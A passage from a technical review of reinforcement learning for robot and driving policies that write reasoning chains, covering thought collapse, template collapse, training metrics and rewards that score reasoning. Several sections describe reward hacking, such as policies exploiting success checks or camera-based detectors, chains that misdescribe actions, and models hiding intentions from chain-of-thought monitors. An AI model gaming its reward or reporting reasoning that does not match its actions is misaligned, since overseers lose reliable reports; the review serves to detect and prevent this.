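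The researchers ran two stricter checks for signs of planning. About 37% of the chains contained words from at least two stages of a task, such as grasping and placing, and 38% contained a phrase linking the goal or the scene to the next step. The first figure was 33% under the new limits and 40% under normal conditions. Neither check gave any sign of a collapse in the text, but the researchers did not run them on chains from the supervised version, so the results don't show whether the reward changed the text.

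Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, compared chains from the same version of DeepThinkVLA with the camera images. A vision-language model acted as the judge, and it found an error in 42.8% of the chains. The result depended heavily on the kind of statement:

| Statement in the chain | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| Which object is involved | 94.4% |
| Where things are | 82.2% |
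| Whether the gripper is holding something | 69.3% |
| What to do next | 68.8% |

Object names, which the keyword audit could check, were usually right. The most common errors were about whether the gripper was holding something and what it should do next. In one scene, the policy wrote that it was holding a moka pot and would put it on the stove, but the gripper was empty.

The overall error rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because Karnik and colleagues built their dataset from scenes in which repeated samples of the policy's reasoning chain contradicted one another. They chose those scenes because they are the most useful for training an error detector. The judge can also make mistakes. Still, a policy can have an error rate near this level and succeed often, as we would expect if the reward does little to make the text true.

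The researchers also compared the chains with the gripper's movements in 1,509 episodes on LIBERO-Plus. About 81% of the chains included an intention to grasp or release something. During the action chunk that followed, the gripper moved in the intended direction in 9.0% of these cases, in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and by no more than two millimetres in the other 76.1%.

The 9.0% figure may overstate the mismatch. A chain names the next subgoal, and the arm may need several chunks to reach the object, so a gripper that stays still for ten steps may still be following the plan. Movement in the opposite direction is harder to explain. When a chain called for a release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%.

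In a smaller experiment, Karnik and colleagues replaced the chains throughout 100 episodes. Success was 86% with the policy's own chains, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size found under the new joint limits. The gripper command differed from the original rollout in 22.2% of action chunks with gibberish, 19.1% with correct reasoning and 18.6% with no chain, so the chain had some causal influence on the arm's movements. But correcting the text did not bring the gripper detectably closer to its target, which suggests that this influence did not consistently follow the chain's meaning.

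### Driving planners

Foutter and colleagues examined Alpamayo, a family of driving planners from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They ran the supervised version and the version trained with reinforcement learning on the same 200 scenes. One annotator recorded whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had predicted a path closer to the expert's, measuring sideways and forward errors separately.

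A better path was not a reliable sign of better reasoning. Sideways error fell most reliably in scenes where the annotator preferred the later version's reasoning, but the path also often improved where the annotator preferred the supervised version's reasoning or where neither version's reasoning fitted the scene. When the two versions' reasoning was similar in quality, forward error fell about as often with well-grounded reasoning as with poorly grounded reasoning.

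Foutter and colleagues call the link between the two inconclusive, and their data don't support a stronger conclusion. They divided 200 scenes into six categories averaging 33 scenes each, so the standard error of a category's win rate is about nine percentage points. A second annotator might also have sorted the scenes differently. Elsewhere, they cite Alpamayo's training as an example of rewarding reasoning that matches an expert's and checking that it agrees with the action. If the version they tested was trained this way, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of outcome rewards alone.

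In a cleaner experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained their own planner on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. They started from a supervised version and rewarded low path error. They then tested the planner on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and used Gemini, a commercial vision-language model, to check whether the parts of each output were consistent with each other.

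| Measure | Supervised | After training on path error |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (lower is better) | 6.117 | 4.169 |
| Description fits the image | 48.0% | 51.7% |
| Justification fits the scene | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% |
| Passes all five checks | 27.7% | 43.4% |

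Training on the outcome improved consistency here. The share of outputs that passed every check rose by 15.7 points, and on held-out American scenes it rose from 31.8% to 47.4%. These results show that outcome rewards do not always make reasoning less consistent. But 56.6% of the outputs on German roads still failed at least one check, and nearly half of the scene descriptions did not fit the image.

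Scores rose most on the two checks that involve the path, by 13.5 and 15.9 points. They rose by 0.4 to 4.2 points on the three checks that involve only the image and the text. This could happen without a stronger connection between the reasoning and the path. The planner had learned to write its reasoning from annotations that explained an expert's driving. If its text stayed much the same while its path moved closer to the expert's, the two would agree more often, even if the planner computed the path entirely from the image.

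Song, Huai and colleagues offer another comparison in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write a chain of reasoning and then a path, using about 50,000 examples based on real driving. The input included camera images and a text record of the car's speed, past positions and route. They then trained the model with GRPO on 1,000 new examples, rewarding accurate positions and speeds and the correct layout.

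Reinforcement learning did not improve this planner. Its closed-loop driving score (out of 100, over three seconds) fell from 92.4 to 91.7, and its average path error rose from 0.33 to 0.36 metres. Supervised planners that wrote no reasoning scored 92.6 with camera images and 92.5 without them. The text record of the car's motion was apparently enough to predict most of the path, so the images and the reasoning could improve the predictions only slightly.

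Song and colleagues then tested whether the planner trained with GRPO still relied on the record of the car's past positions. They mirrored the sideways part of those positions, so that a car drifting left appeared to have drifted right. The planned path switched direction too. In every output they inspected, the written reasoning was still correct for the original direction, while the path went the other way. The test shows that reinforcement learning had not removed the shortcut. They did not run it on the same planner before GRPO, so it does not show whether training had made the shortcut stronger.

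A planner that skipped supervised fine-tuning gained far more, with GRPO raising its closed-loop score from 37.0 to 84.5. Another planner, trained with GRPO but without the record of the car's motion, reached only 55.4. Training on the reward could therefore make a model drive much better, but most of the improvement depended on the motion record, which made reasoning about the scene largely unnecessary.

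### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because some tasks depend more on the written reasoning than others. For the planner built by Song and colleagues, the car's recent motion nearly specifies the path, and on LIBERO the instruction and image specify the task. Both policies could therefore earn reward without writing better reasoning, unlike the model that played NumberLine, so results from one kind of task don't reliably predict results from the other.

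The effect also depends on how consistent the model was before this training. Zhao and colleagues found that vision-language models' answers agreed less often with their reasoning as training progressed, whereas the planner trained by Foutter and colleagues became more consistent. One likely reason is that the supervised planner's paths were often poor. Only 43.2% of them fitted the justification, so better driving alone could make the two match more often. A model whose answers already follow from its reasoning has less room to improve and more room to become inconsistent.

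The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving models on how well their reasoning agreed with their actions and on how changing the reasoning affected their driving. ORION had the highest agreement, but changing its reasoning had no real effect on its driving. Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement, but its reasoning strongly affected what it did. Karnik and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to corrections. In one scene, the model was turning left and had a yellow arrow, but it planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. It slowed down when the researchers substituted the correct reasoning.

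The gain in consistency that Foutter and colleagues measured therefore doesn't show that their planner came to rely more on its reasoning. Testing that would require altering the reasoning chains both before and after training and comparing the effects. *Of Chains and Gains* reports such a test on models that rate image quality. After training, the chains were more useful, but the ratings depended on them less. For DeepThinkVLA, the only before-and-after test used blank chains. Trinh and colleagues ran a more revealing test, swapping object names in the chains, but on only one version of the policy.

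## How training goes wrong and how it shows

DeepThinkVLA kept its success rate during reinforcement learning, and its written reasoning still passed basic checks. Other training runs went worse, with some agents' reasoning deteriorating into stock phrases and some policies earning their reward in ways nobody had planned. These problems often show up in the success rate late or not at all, so developers need to measure other things during training.

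### Thought collapse

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called thought collapse. During reinforcement learning, an agent's reasoning chains lose their variety and stop matching the situation, and the agent starts taking invalid actions. The main example is a card game called 24 points. The agent sees a picture of four playing cards and must build a formula that uses all four numbers and equals 24, adding one number or operator at a time. A correct formula earns 10 points, while an illegal move or a wrong formula loses 1. A solution can take more than ten moves.

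The agent was LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues first trained it using Zhai and colleagues' method, with a reward that depended only on its moves. Its chains of thought became fragmentary and similar to one another. At two later checkpoints, the agent wrote in different states of the game that it should append 10 to the formula, then played 10. The same decline occurred with a 13-billion-parameter model and in a run twice as long.

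Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which never scores the chain. This fits the gradient argument above, but success was also very rare in this game. The agent solved 3.0% of games before training and 2.5% after, while its average score rose from −15.3 to −13.0. Most score differences between attempts must therefore have come from penalties, and an agent can learn to avoid some penalties without learning the arithmetic.

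Their remedy adds a second model, the corrector, which reads the image and the agent's chain at every step. It checks whether the agent identified the cards correctly and whether the reasoning holds, and then rewrites the chain. The corrector was GPT-4o, a commercial model, with access to a program that lists the formulas that reach 24. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_PPO(action) + L_SFT(corrected chain)

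The first term trains the moves on the game's reward, and the second trains the agent to imitate the corrected text. The agent reaches different states as it improves, so imitating only the latest corrections could make it forget earlier ones. The researchers therefore kept all past corrections and sampled from them. They also ended a game once the agent could no longer reach 24.

| Model | 24 points | ALFWorld, images only |
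|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 3.0% | 6% |
| Outcome reward only | 2.5% | 4% |
| Imitating corrected chains only | 11.0% | not reported |
| Corrected chains and outcome reward | 17.5% | 17% |
| The corrector itself, with its program | 13.5% | not reported |

More than half of the improvement on the 24 points game came from imitating the corrected chains, and the rest came when the reward was added. The trained agent also scored four points higher than its corrector. If the test used about 200 games, as rates in steps of half a point suggest, the standard error of that lead is 3.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

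Wei and colleagues removed the written room descriptions from ALFWorld because models had relied on them and neglected the images. The agent trained on outcomes alone then succeeded only at the simplest type of task, picking up an object and placing it. Zhai and colleagues' agent, which received the same kind of reward but had the descriptions, did better than the corrected agent did without them. Access to written descriptions therefore mattered at least as much as correction did.

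Correction had to continue throughout training. When the researchers gradually reduced its weight, the agent's outputs showed signs of collapsing again, so the success reward did not preserve good reasoning once the agent had learned to write it. Removing the corrector's program eliminated the improvement. Training the agent to imitate the corrector's actions as well as its text worked poorly, because the corrector sometimes approved a move that contradicted the written reasoning.

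These comparisons are good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence about what causes the collapse, because the full method adds a capable teacher, a format reward, a repetition penalty and early stopping all at once. They also don't show how much the agent's moves depend on the corrected text, since none of them changes a chain of thought at run time.

### Training runs that did not collapse

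On shorter card games, which usually take five moves or fewer, Wei and colleagues found that the outcome reward was enough and that collapse was rare. Success rose from 59.5% to 90.5% on NumberLine and from 25.5% to 40.1% on blackjack.

*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training can also work well on longer visual tasks. They trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on two grid puzzles, navigation through simulated rooms, object handling with a simulated robot arm, and writing code to redraw a picture. In the training runs shown in the table, the model was rewarded for its performance on the task and the layout of its output, but not for whether its text was true.

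| Chain required by the layout | Navigation | Robot arm | Average score, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24% | 0% | 0.21 |
| No chain | 0% | 0% | 0.28 |
| Free text | 67% | 66% | 0.67 |
| Scene, plan and predicted result | 79% | 91% | 0.76 |

The agents with chains clearly learned the tasks. The comparison with the no-chain agent exaggerates how much the chains helped, because that agent ended up worse at navigation than the untrained model, which suggests that its training failed for some other reason. The arm tasks were also unusually easy to express in text, because the model received a list of object positions and issued commands such as "pick" with coordinates, so its chain could contain the entire action. The success rates for individual arm tasks differ by multiples of about an eighth, which suggests that there were only a few test scenes.

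Even in these successful runs, the agents' responses were varied and descriptive early in training but became shorter and followed templates by the end. Uniform text is therefore a failure only when it no longer changes with the parts of the scene that matter to the action.

### Signs that appear before success falls

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tracked collapse step by step in text-only agents, most of them with half a billion parameters. The agents played a two-option betting game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. For each update, the agents made 16 attempts from each of eight starting states.

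In the betting game, the options had names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer". The agent considered what each name might imply about risk and reward in its early reasoning chains, but repeated fixed phrases in later ones. The researchers call this pattern the Echo Trap, because the agent trains on its own output and reinforces whichever phrases happened to earn a reward.

The first sign of collapse was often a narrowing spread of rewards among attempts from the same starting state. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not collapse until step 90. In the betting game, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, and the average reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, the spread gave no early warning because both fell at around step 10. Spikes in the gradient norm, the overall size of an update, came later, and runs usually did not recover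 after them.

A narrow spread can also mean that the agent has mastered the task, so developers need to check the success rate too. In either case, the attempts provide little information for training, so in *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained only on the starting states with the widest spread. Training on the top 75% of states delayed collapse on Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and training on the top half prevented it.

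On WebShop, a simulated online store, a larger model improved without any of these measures. The researchers suggest that it benefited from a strong command of language and high rewards from the start.

### Varied text that ignores the scene

Developers often monitor entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's output is. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues show that entropy can stay high while the reasoning loses its connection to the input. They divide the variety of the chains into two parts:

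H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input and Z is the chain. H(Z) is the total variety of the chains, and H(Z | X) is the variety among chains written for the same input. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the chain depends on the input.

Suppose a robot works in ten kitchens equally often. If it picks one of ten stock sentences at random in every kitchen, H(Z | X) is 3.3 bits and I(X; Z) is zero. If it always writes the same distinct sentence for each kitchen, the two values are reversed. The total variety is the same, but the text depends on the kitchen only in the second case. The researchers call the first case template collapse.

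Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so a matching test serves as a substitute. For each reasoning chain, the test computes the probability the model assigns to it given each input in the batch, then picks the input that makes the chain most probable. With 64 inputs, random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. The test needs no second model. In training runs without any countermeasure, the matching score fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high.

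Across many runs, a related score had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The score is useful but far from decisive. In one experiment, discarding the attempts with middling rewards raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 16.8%, even though the estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

The matching test also needs adapting for robots, because a chain that merely repeats the object named in the instruction would be easy to match even if the policy had ignored the image. A fairer test would use the same instruction in different scenes, such as "turn on the stove" with the stove in different places. A policy that always named the wrong drawer would still pass, because its text would depend on the scene.

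Selecting inputs by how widely their rewards varied helped here too. With PPO, it raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. An image-based agent on Frozen Lake improved from 19.5% to 79.0%, but a text-based one trained with GRPO fell by three percentage points. The benefit disappeared when the game was mostly random, because the variation in rewards then reflected luck.

Chain length is easier to log but harder to interpret. In *RAGEN-2*, reasoning also became shorter in agents that controlled a simulated robot arm or navigated through rooms. In the earlier *RAGEN* experiments, chains shrank from 66 to 18 tokens in the betting game and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. Yet agents trained with chains chose correctly in 100% of the betting games, compared with 81% for agents trained without them. In Sokoban, the difference was less than one percentage point. A short chain can be enough for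 a simple choice, so a drop in length is a reason to read the chains more closely.

### Starting from a better policy

Another way to prevent collapse is to improve the policy before reinforcement learning. Gao, Lee and colleagues did this in *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) with a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They deleted one step at a time from each example chain and kept the chain only if at least one deletion made the answer wrong and another model gave the chain full marks for its logic and use of the image.

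Supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 such examples raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 79.0%. Reinforcement learning then added half a point, compared with 0.2 points for the model that skipped the examples. Better examples clearly improved the answers, but accuracy scores and reward curves do not show whether the reasoning stayed faithful during reinforcement learning.

The starting policy matters for robots too. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations before reinforcement learning on five two-armed tasks.

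| Demonstrations | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Without demonstrations, no attempt succeeded. This failure is easy to recognise, because the share of groups with identical results stays at 100%.

### Success by an unintended route

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A simulator's success check makes this possible. For example, if the check only requires a bowl to be on a plate, an arm that drops the bowl from a height could pass as easily as one that sets it down.

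Li and colleagues describe a borderline case from RoboTwin 2.0, in a task where the robot must move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in tasks that required placing one object beside another. The researchers call this "pushcut" and present it as a discovery, because the policy found a more efficient method that nobody had demonstrated. They note that pushing and grasping earned the same reward.

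Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what the developer wanted. Pushing is a good solution if the can only has to end up beside the pot, but a poor one if the can is open and full, the table scratches easily, or the task was meant to teach grasping. The success rate on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but it would be the same in any of these situations.

If a policy that writes reasoning, unlike this one, made the same discovery, its text could stop matching its movement. Its annotated demonstrations would have taught it to write that it was about to grasp the can, and the drift penalty would favour keeping that sentence. The arm could then push the can while the text described a grasp, and every success would reinforce both the push and the false description.

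Developers can look for such changes by logging how the policy succeeds as well as how often. For the can task, they could record how often the gripper closes on the can and how high the can rises. If success goes up while grasps disappear, they should watch the rollouts. Developers who need a grasp can add it to the success check. They could also place a low barrier between the can and the pot to see whether the policy can still lift the can when pushing fails.

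A physical robot has no simulator state to check, so a learned detector may have to determine success from camera images. The policy could then exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by leaving an object where it only looks correctly placed from the camera's position. The success rate measured by the detector would rise while real success stayed flat. Regularly checking a random sample of the rollouts marked successful, by hand or with a second camera, would reveal the gap.

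### Exploits missing from the chain

An outcome reward gives a policy no incentive to mention an exploit in its reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines language models on science questions, conjectures that shortcuts are a rational response to rewards for final answers. Guessing an answer and then checking it earns more than giving up, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether it was guessed or derived. The paper does not claim to have shown that training causes the shortcuts, and it proposes a controlled training experiment to test this.

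Training on outcomes can make a model's written reasoning more informative for a while. Earlier work had reported that a language model's chain of thought reflects its internal computation better in the first stages of such training. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that this improvement depended strongly on the training data, particularly its diversity and whether it included examples of following instructions. Better performance on the tasks did not imply more transparent reasoning. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to less random output and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to greater reliance on the chain of thought. The chain could therefore describe the question better without revealing more about how the model answered it.

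When exploiting a flaw requires many steps of reasoning, models often reveal their intention in the chain of thought, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Supervising the chain of thought can then reduce such exploits, though too much pressure may teach a model to hide its intention.

These results concern models that output text. In robot control, exploits probably work without a written plan more often. A policy can learn to push a can through small changes to its motor commands, without generating the word "push". A household agent that needed a long series of commands to exploit a bug in its game would be more likely to write the plan down.

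In an experiment by Song and colleagues, a driving planner followed a mirrored record of the car's motion, and its chain of thought did not reveal this shortcut. This is only a partial parallel, because the shortcut was not a flaw in the reward.

When the written reasoning doesn't reveal a problem, testing how early the action becomes fixed could help. Yu and colleagues note that other researchers have used a measure similar to their truncation test to detect reward hacking in mathematics and programming tasks. A model that exploits a shortcut may settle on its answer before it has written much reasoning. This sign is weaker for robots, because a policy that isn't exploiting a shortcut can also compute most of its movement directly from the image.

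### Text that only satisfies the format check

If a format reward checks only for two markers, an empty chain or the same sentence repeated in every scene will pass. The Llama model that came to write "reasoning process here" is an extreme example. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues found that almost every output in a run could have the correct layout while the chains hardly depended on the input.

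Giving the format reward a small weight does not always keep its influence small. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, seven have the correct layout, and the format reward is 0.1. GRPO then computes

mean = 0.7/8 = 0.0875

std = 0.1 × √(0.875 × 0.125) = 0.0331

advantage of correct layout = (0.1 − 0.0875) / 0.0331 = +0.38

advantage of wrong layout = (0 − 0.0875) / 0.0331 = −2.65

When all eight rollouts in a group succeed or all eight fail, only the format reward distinguishes them. If seven follow the format and one doesn't, the advantages are as large as those from seven successes and one failure. Even a format reward of 0.001 would have this effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. On very easy or very hard tasks, the policy can therefore learn mainly format. Discarding groups with identical task results prevents this, provided the filter is based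 on task success and not total reward.

Agents can also have the opposite problem and write text that breaks the layout. In the card game, the software picked a legal move at random whenever it could not find one in the agent's output, so an agent could avoid the penalty for an illegal move by writing unreadable text. Wei and colleagues added a format reward and a repetition penalty, which made the layout much more stable. A penalty for repetition within a chain still lets the agent reuse the same chain in every scene, and a minimum length could encourage padding. Comparing chains across scenes addresses this reuse more directly.

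### What to record during training

The measurements are most useful when developers take them at regular intervals on the same starting positions, beginning with the supervised policy. Detecting small changes takes many rollouts. At a success rate of 90%, with 500 rollouts using written chains and 500 using blank ones, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. In simulation, developers can check statements about positions and grasps against the state of the scene instead of relying on another model's judgement.

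| What to log | How to measure it | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Completed rollouts, spread of results within groups, and a sample of successes checked by hand | Success falls, the spread narrows without mastery, or the checked sample contains false successes | False or unused reasoning |
| Chain variety | Matching chains to their scenes within one task | Matching falls toward chance | Text that changes with the scene but is false |
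| Chain length | Average tokens, plus the share of empty or repeated chains | A steady fall or a sudden jump | Short chains that still help, or long ones full of padding |
| Truth about the scene | Comparing stated objects, positions and grasps with the simulator | Accuracy falls while success holds or rises | True statements that do not affect the action |
| Blank-chain gap | Success with written chains minus success with blank ones | The gap shrinks on tasks where chains used to help | False chains that still mislead the arm |

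## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A developer who finds that a policy's reasoning chains are false, or disconnected from its movements, can score the chain as well as the outcome. Most rewards of this kind have the form

R = R_outcome + Σₖ wₖ Cₖ

Each Cₖ is the result of one check on the reasoning, and wₖ is its weight. The joint reward that Yu and colleagues used for language models has this form. The corrector in Wei and colleagues' card game is related, but it rewrites the reasoning instead of scoring it. For driving and robotics, the main choice is whether to compare the reasoning with an expert's, with the policy's own movement, or with the scene.

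### A judge of the text

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving planner that writes a reasoning chain and then a six-second path. During reinforcement learning, a large reasoning model judges the planner's chain against the annotated chain for that scene and the latest camera image, scoring it from 0 to 5. A 5 means the planner's chain gives the same behaviour and causes as the annotation. A 3 means the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong. The judge may not be able to drive well, but *Alpamayo-R1* argues that checking an explanation is easier than producing one.

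The experiment began with a supervised planner of half a billion parameters and combined up to three rewards.

| Rewards used | Path error (ADE) | Judge's score | Path agrees with reasoning | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Judge | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Judge and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Judge, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

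When the judge's score was the only reward, the chains moved much closer to the annotations, but the path matched the chain less often and the path's error rose slightly. This can happen because the judge scores only the chain. Every path that might follow a given chain gets the same reward, so the gradient term that trains the action averages to zero, and the path changes only as a side effect of updates to the text.

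Some of the rise from 3.1 to 4.5 may also reflect the judge's preferences, because the same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the score. The experiment had no run with a path reward alone, so it does not show how much of the later improvement an ordinary outcome reward would have achieved.

### A rule that compares words with movement

*Alpamayo-R1* computes its consistency reward without a judge. Software converts the path into basic movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and searches the reasoning chain for the intended behaviour. The reward is 1 if both the speed and the steering match, and 0 otherwise. It is also 0 if the software can't find a recognisable decision in the chain, which discourages vague text.

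Adding this reward raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.85 and reduced path error to 1.92 metres. In one scene, the supervised planner wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. After training, the path completed the whole sequence. The safety reward, which penalises unsafe or implausible paths, then reduced close encounters with little effect on the other measures.

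Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, relied on a consistency rule almost alone. Their planner drives through roadworks, where cones and barriers override the painted lanes. It writes a chain, names one of five steering manoeuvres, and outputs 15 waypoints as positions in the camera image. The rule classifies the path by its average curvature:

κ = mean of (vᵢ × vᵢ₊₁) / (|vᵢ| |vᵢ₊₁|)

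Here vᵢ is the step from one waypoint to the next, and × is the cross product, which is positive for a right turn in these coordinates. A path counts as going straight if its curvature is between −0.03 and 0.03, as steering sharply if its curvature is 0.08 or more in either direction, and as steering otherwise. The reward is 1 if the path matches the named manoeuvre, 0.5 if only the sharpness is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The reward is also 0 if the output has the wrong layout.

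Agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%, but the training rewarded agreement directly, so this shows only that it worked as intended. The collision rate is more informative because no reward depended on it, and it fell from 11.49% to 7.03%. Average error over all 15 waypoints fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, although it rose slightly over the first five and the first ten. Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with four sets of annotations, and the collision rate fell every time, by between 0.9 and 4.5 percentage points, with the headline result being the largest of the four drops.

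Rewarding agreement may have improved the driving because, when a planner is usually right, the manoeuvre it names and the one it drives match mostly when both are correct. Suppose a scene allows two manoeuvres, and the planner names the right one 80% of the time and, independently, drives the right one 80% of the time. Both are right in 64% of attempts and both are wrong in 4%, so 94% of the attempts that earn the reward are correct. But if the planner is right only 30% of the time at both naming and driving, both are right in 9% of attempts and both are wrong in 49%, so the same reward would strengthen the mistake. A consistency rule used alone therefore reinforces whichever choice the planner already tends to make.

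The drawer example shows how such a rule affects dependence on the text. With q as the probability of writing "left", the correct drawer, and p_L and p_R as the arm's chances of going left after "left" and "right", the chance that text and movement agree is

A = q p_L + (1 − q)(1 − p_R)

Suppose the arm goes left 97% of the time, regardless of the text. Writing "left" then matches the movement in 97% of attempts and writing "right" in 3%, so the rule strongly favours "left" and the policy learns to predict its own arm's movement. A supervisor can then read the chain to find out where the arm will go, but editing the chain would still not redirect it.

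The rule also trains the arm. After the wrong word, "right", the arm earns the success reward by going left and the agreement reward by going right. If J is the chance of success and w is the weight on agreement, the net pressure on p_R is

d(J + wA)/dp_R = (1 − q)(1 − w)

The arm learns to ignore the wrong word when the weight w is below 1, and to follow it and open the wrong drawer when w is above 1. Choosing w therefore means trading the policy's robustness to errors in its written reasoning against a person's ability to steer it by rewriting that reasoning. A developer who sets w by success rate alone may make this choice without noticing.

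### A learned critic with five checks

A rule can detect a left turn, but it can't easily check whether a justification follows from the scene description. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to make the five comparisons described earlier, which run from the camera image through the text to the path.

The critic's training set has 40,000 records, 10,000 from each of four sources. The first is annotated demonstrations and the second is the supervised planner's own output. For the third, the researchers replaced one part of a record, such as its scene description or path, with the corresponding part from another scene. For the fourth, Gemini rewrote one part to introduce a contradiction that a keyword search would miss. Gemini then labelled each of the five comparisons in every record as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart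 of the car's speed.

To test these labels, four people judged 100 of the records. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the comparison. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.52 to 0.83.

Agreement was lowest for the justification, where Gemini agreed with individual annotators less than they agreed with one another (0.39 against 0.53). The formal method compares the justification with the written description, but the labelling prompt instructs Gemini to compare it with the image and disregard the description. A justification could therefore pass even if it cites a pedestrian who is in the image but missing from the planner's description.

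Pinocchio is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned on these labels. Its balanced accuracy, which weights consistent and inconsistent cases equally, was 87% overall on 250 held-out annotations. It was lowest for the justification (78%) and the scene description (81%).

The planner's reward combines path error with the critic's output:

R = −ADE + Σₑ log Pₑ + r_format

Pₑ is the probability that the critic assigns to "consistent" for comparison e, and r_format is +1 for the correct layout and −10 otherwise. Because of the logarithm, one contradiction can outweigh four good results. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms sum to −0.53. If one drops to 0.01, the sum falls to −5.03. The terms have equal weight, so that contradiction lowers the planner's reward as much as 4.5 metres of average path error would.

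### The comparison on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained planners with five different rewards from the same supervised starting point. One was the path-error reward discussed earlier, and another was Pinocchio's. For a third, a general vision-language model with no special training applied the scoring rubric from *Alpamayo-R1*. Its input included the expert's reasoning and path as well as the planner's.

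The last two rewards were attempts to measure dependence directly. The first is positive when the chain z makes the planner more confident of its own path a:

r_reason = tanh(10 [log π(a | o, z) − log π(a | o)])

The second compares the planner's own chain with five chains z′ that imply a different manoeuvre:

r_swap = tanh(10 [p(a | o, z) − mean of p(a | o, z′)])

In this formula, p is the typical probability of a waypoint (the geometric mean over the path). The function tanh keeps both rewards between −1 and 1.

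| Reward | Path error (ADE) | Passes all five checks | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path error | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| General judge | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| r_reason | 5.546 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| r_swap | 4.196 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |

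Training with Pinocchio's reward produced fully consistent output 18 percentage points more often than training on path error alone, though path error was about 4% higher. Its lead in consistency over the general judge was much smaller, at 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 on held-out American scenes. Most of the benefit therefore came from scoring the reasoning at all, and less from training a special critic.

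The planner trained with the general judge described scenes better, probably because that judge could compare its descriptions with the expert's, whereas Pinocchio could check them only against the image. The planner trained with Pinocchio more often drove as its justification called for. A developer with annotated chains could use both rewards together, though the researchers did not test the combination.

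Training with the reward r_reason left the planner slightly less consistent than it was before reinforcement learning. This may be partly due to the formula's scale. The log-probabilities are summed over 24 waypoints, and a total difference of just 0.3 gives tanh(3) = 0.995. If most attempts receive nearly the full reward, the differences GRPO uses to compare them are mostly noise.

Training with r_swap gave almost the same consistency as training with path error alone. The low ADE suggests that training also included a path-error reward, although the published formula for r_swap does not contain one.

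These two results leave open whether rewarding a path's dependence on the written reasoning increases it. The researchers scored whether the path was consistent with the text. A planner that reliably turned right after writing "turn left" would fail that test but could still earn a high r_swap. To learn whether the paths had come to depend more on the text, they would have to alter the trained planners' reasoning chains and see whether the paths changed.

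### One model in every role

Gemini wrote the reasoning in the demonstrations, labelled the critic's training data and scored the finished planners. Training with Pinocchio therefore pushed the planner toward Gemini's standard, while the general judge was a different model. This may account for part of the 3.9-point difference. The human annotators checked Gemini's labels only on records made before reinforcement learning, and that training can steer a planner toward text that a judge tends to overrate. The comparison would be much stronger if people scored a sample of the final outputs without knowing which reward each planner was trained with.

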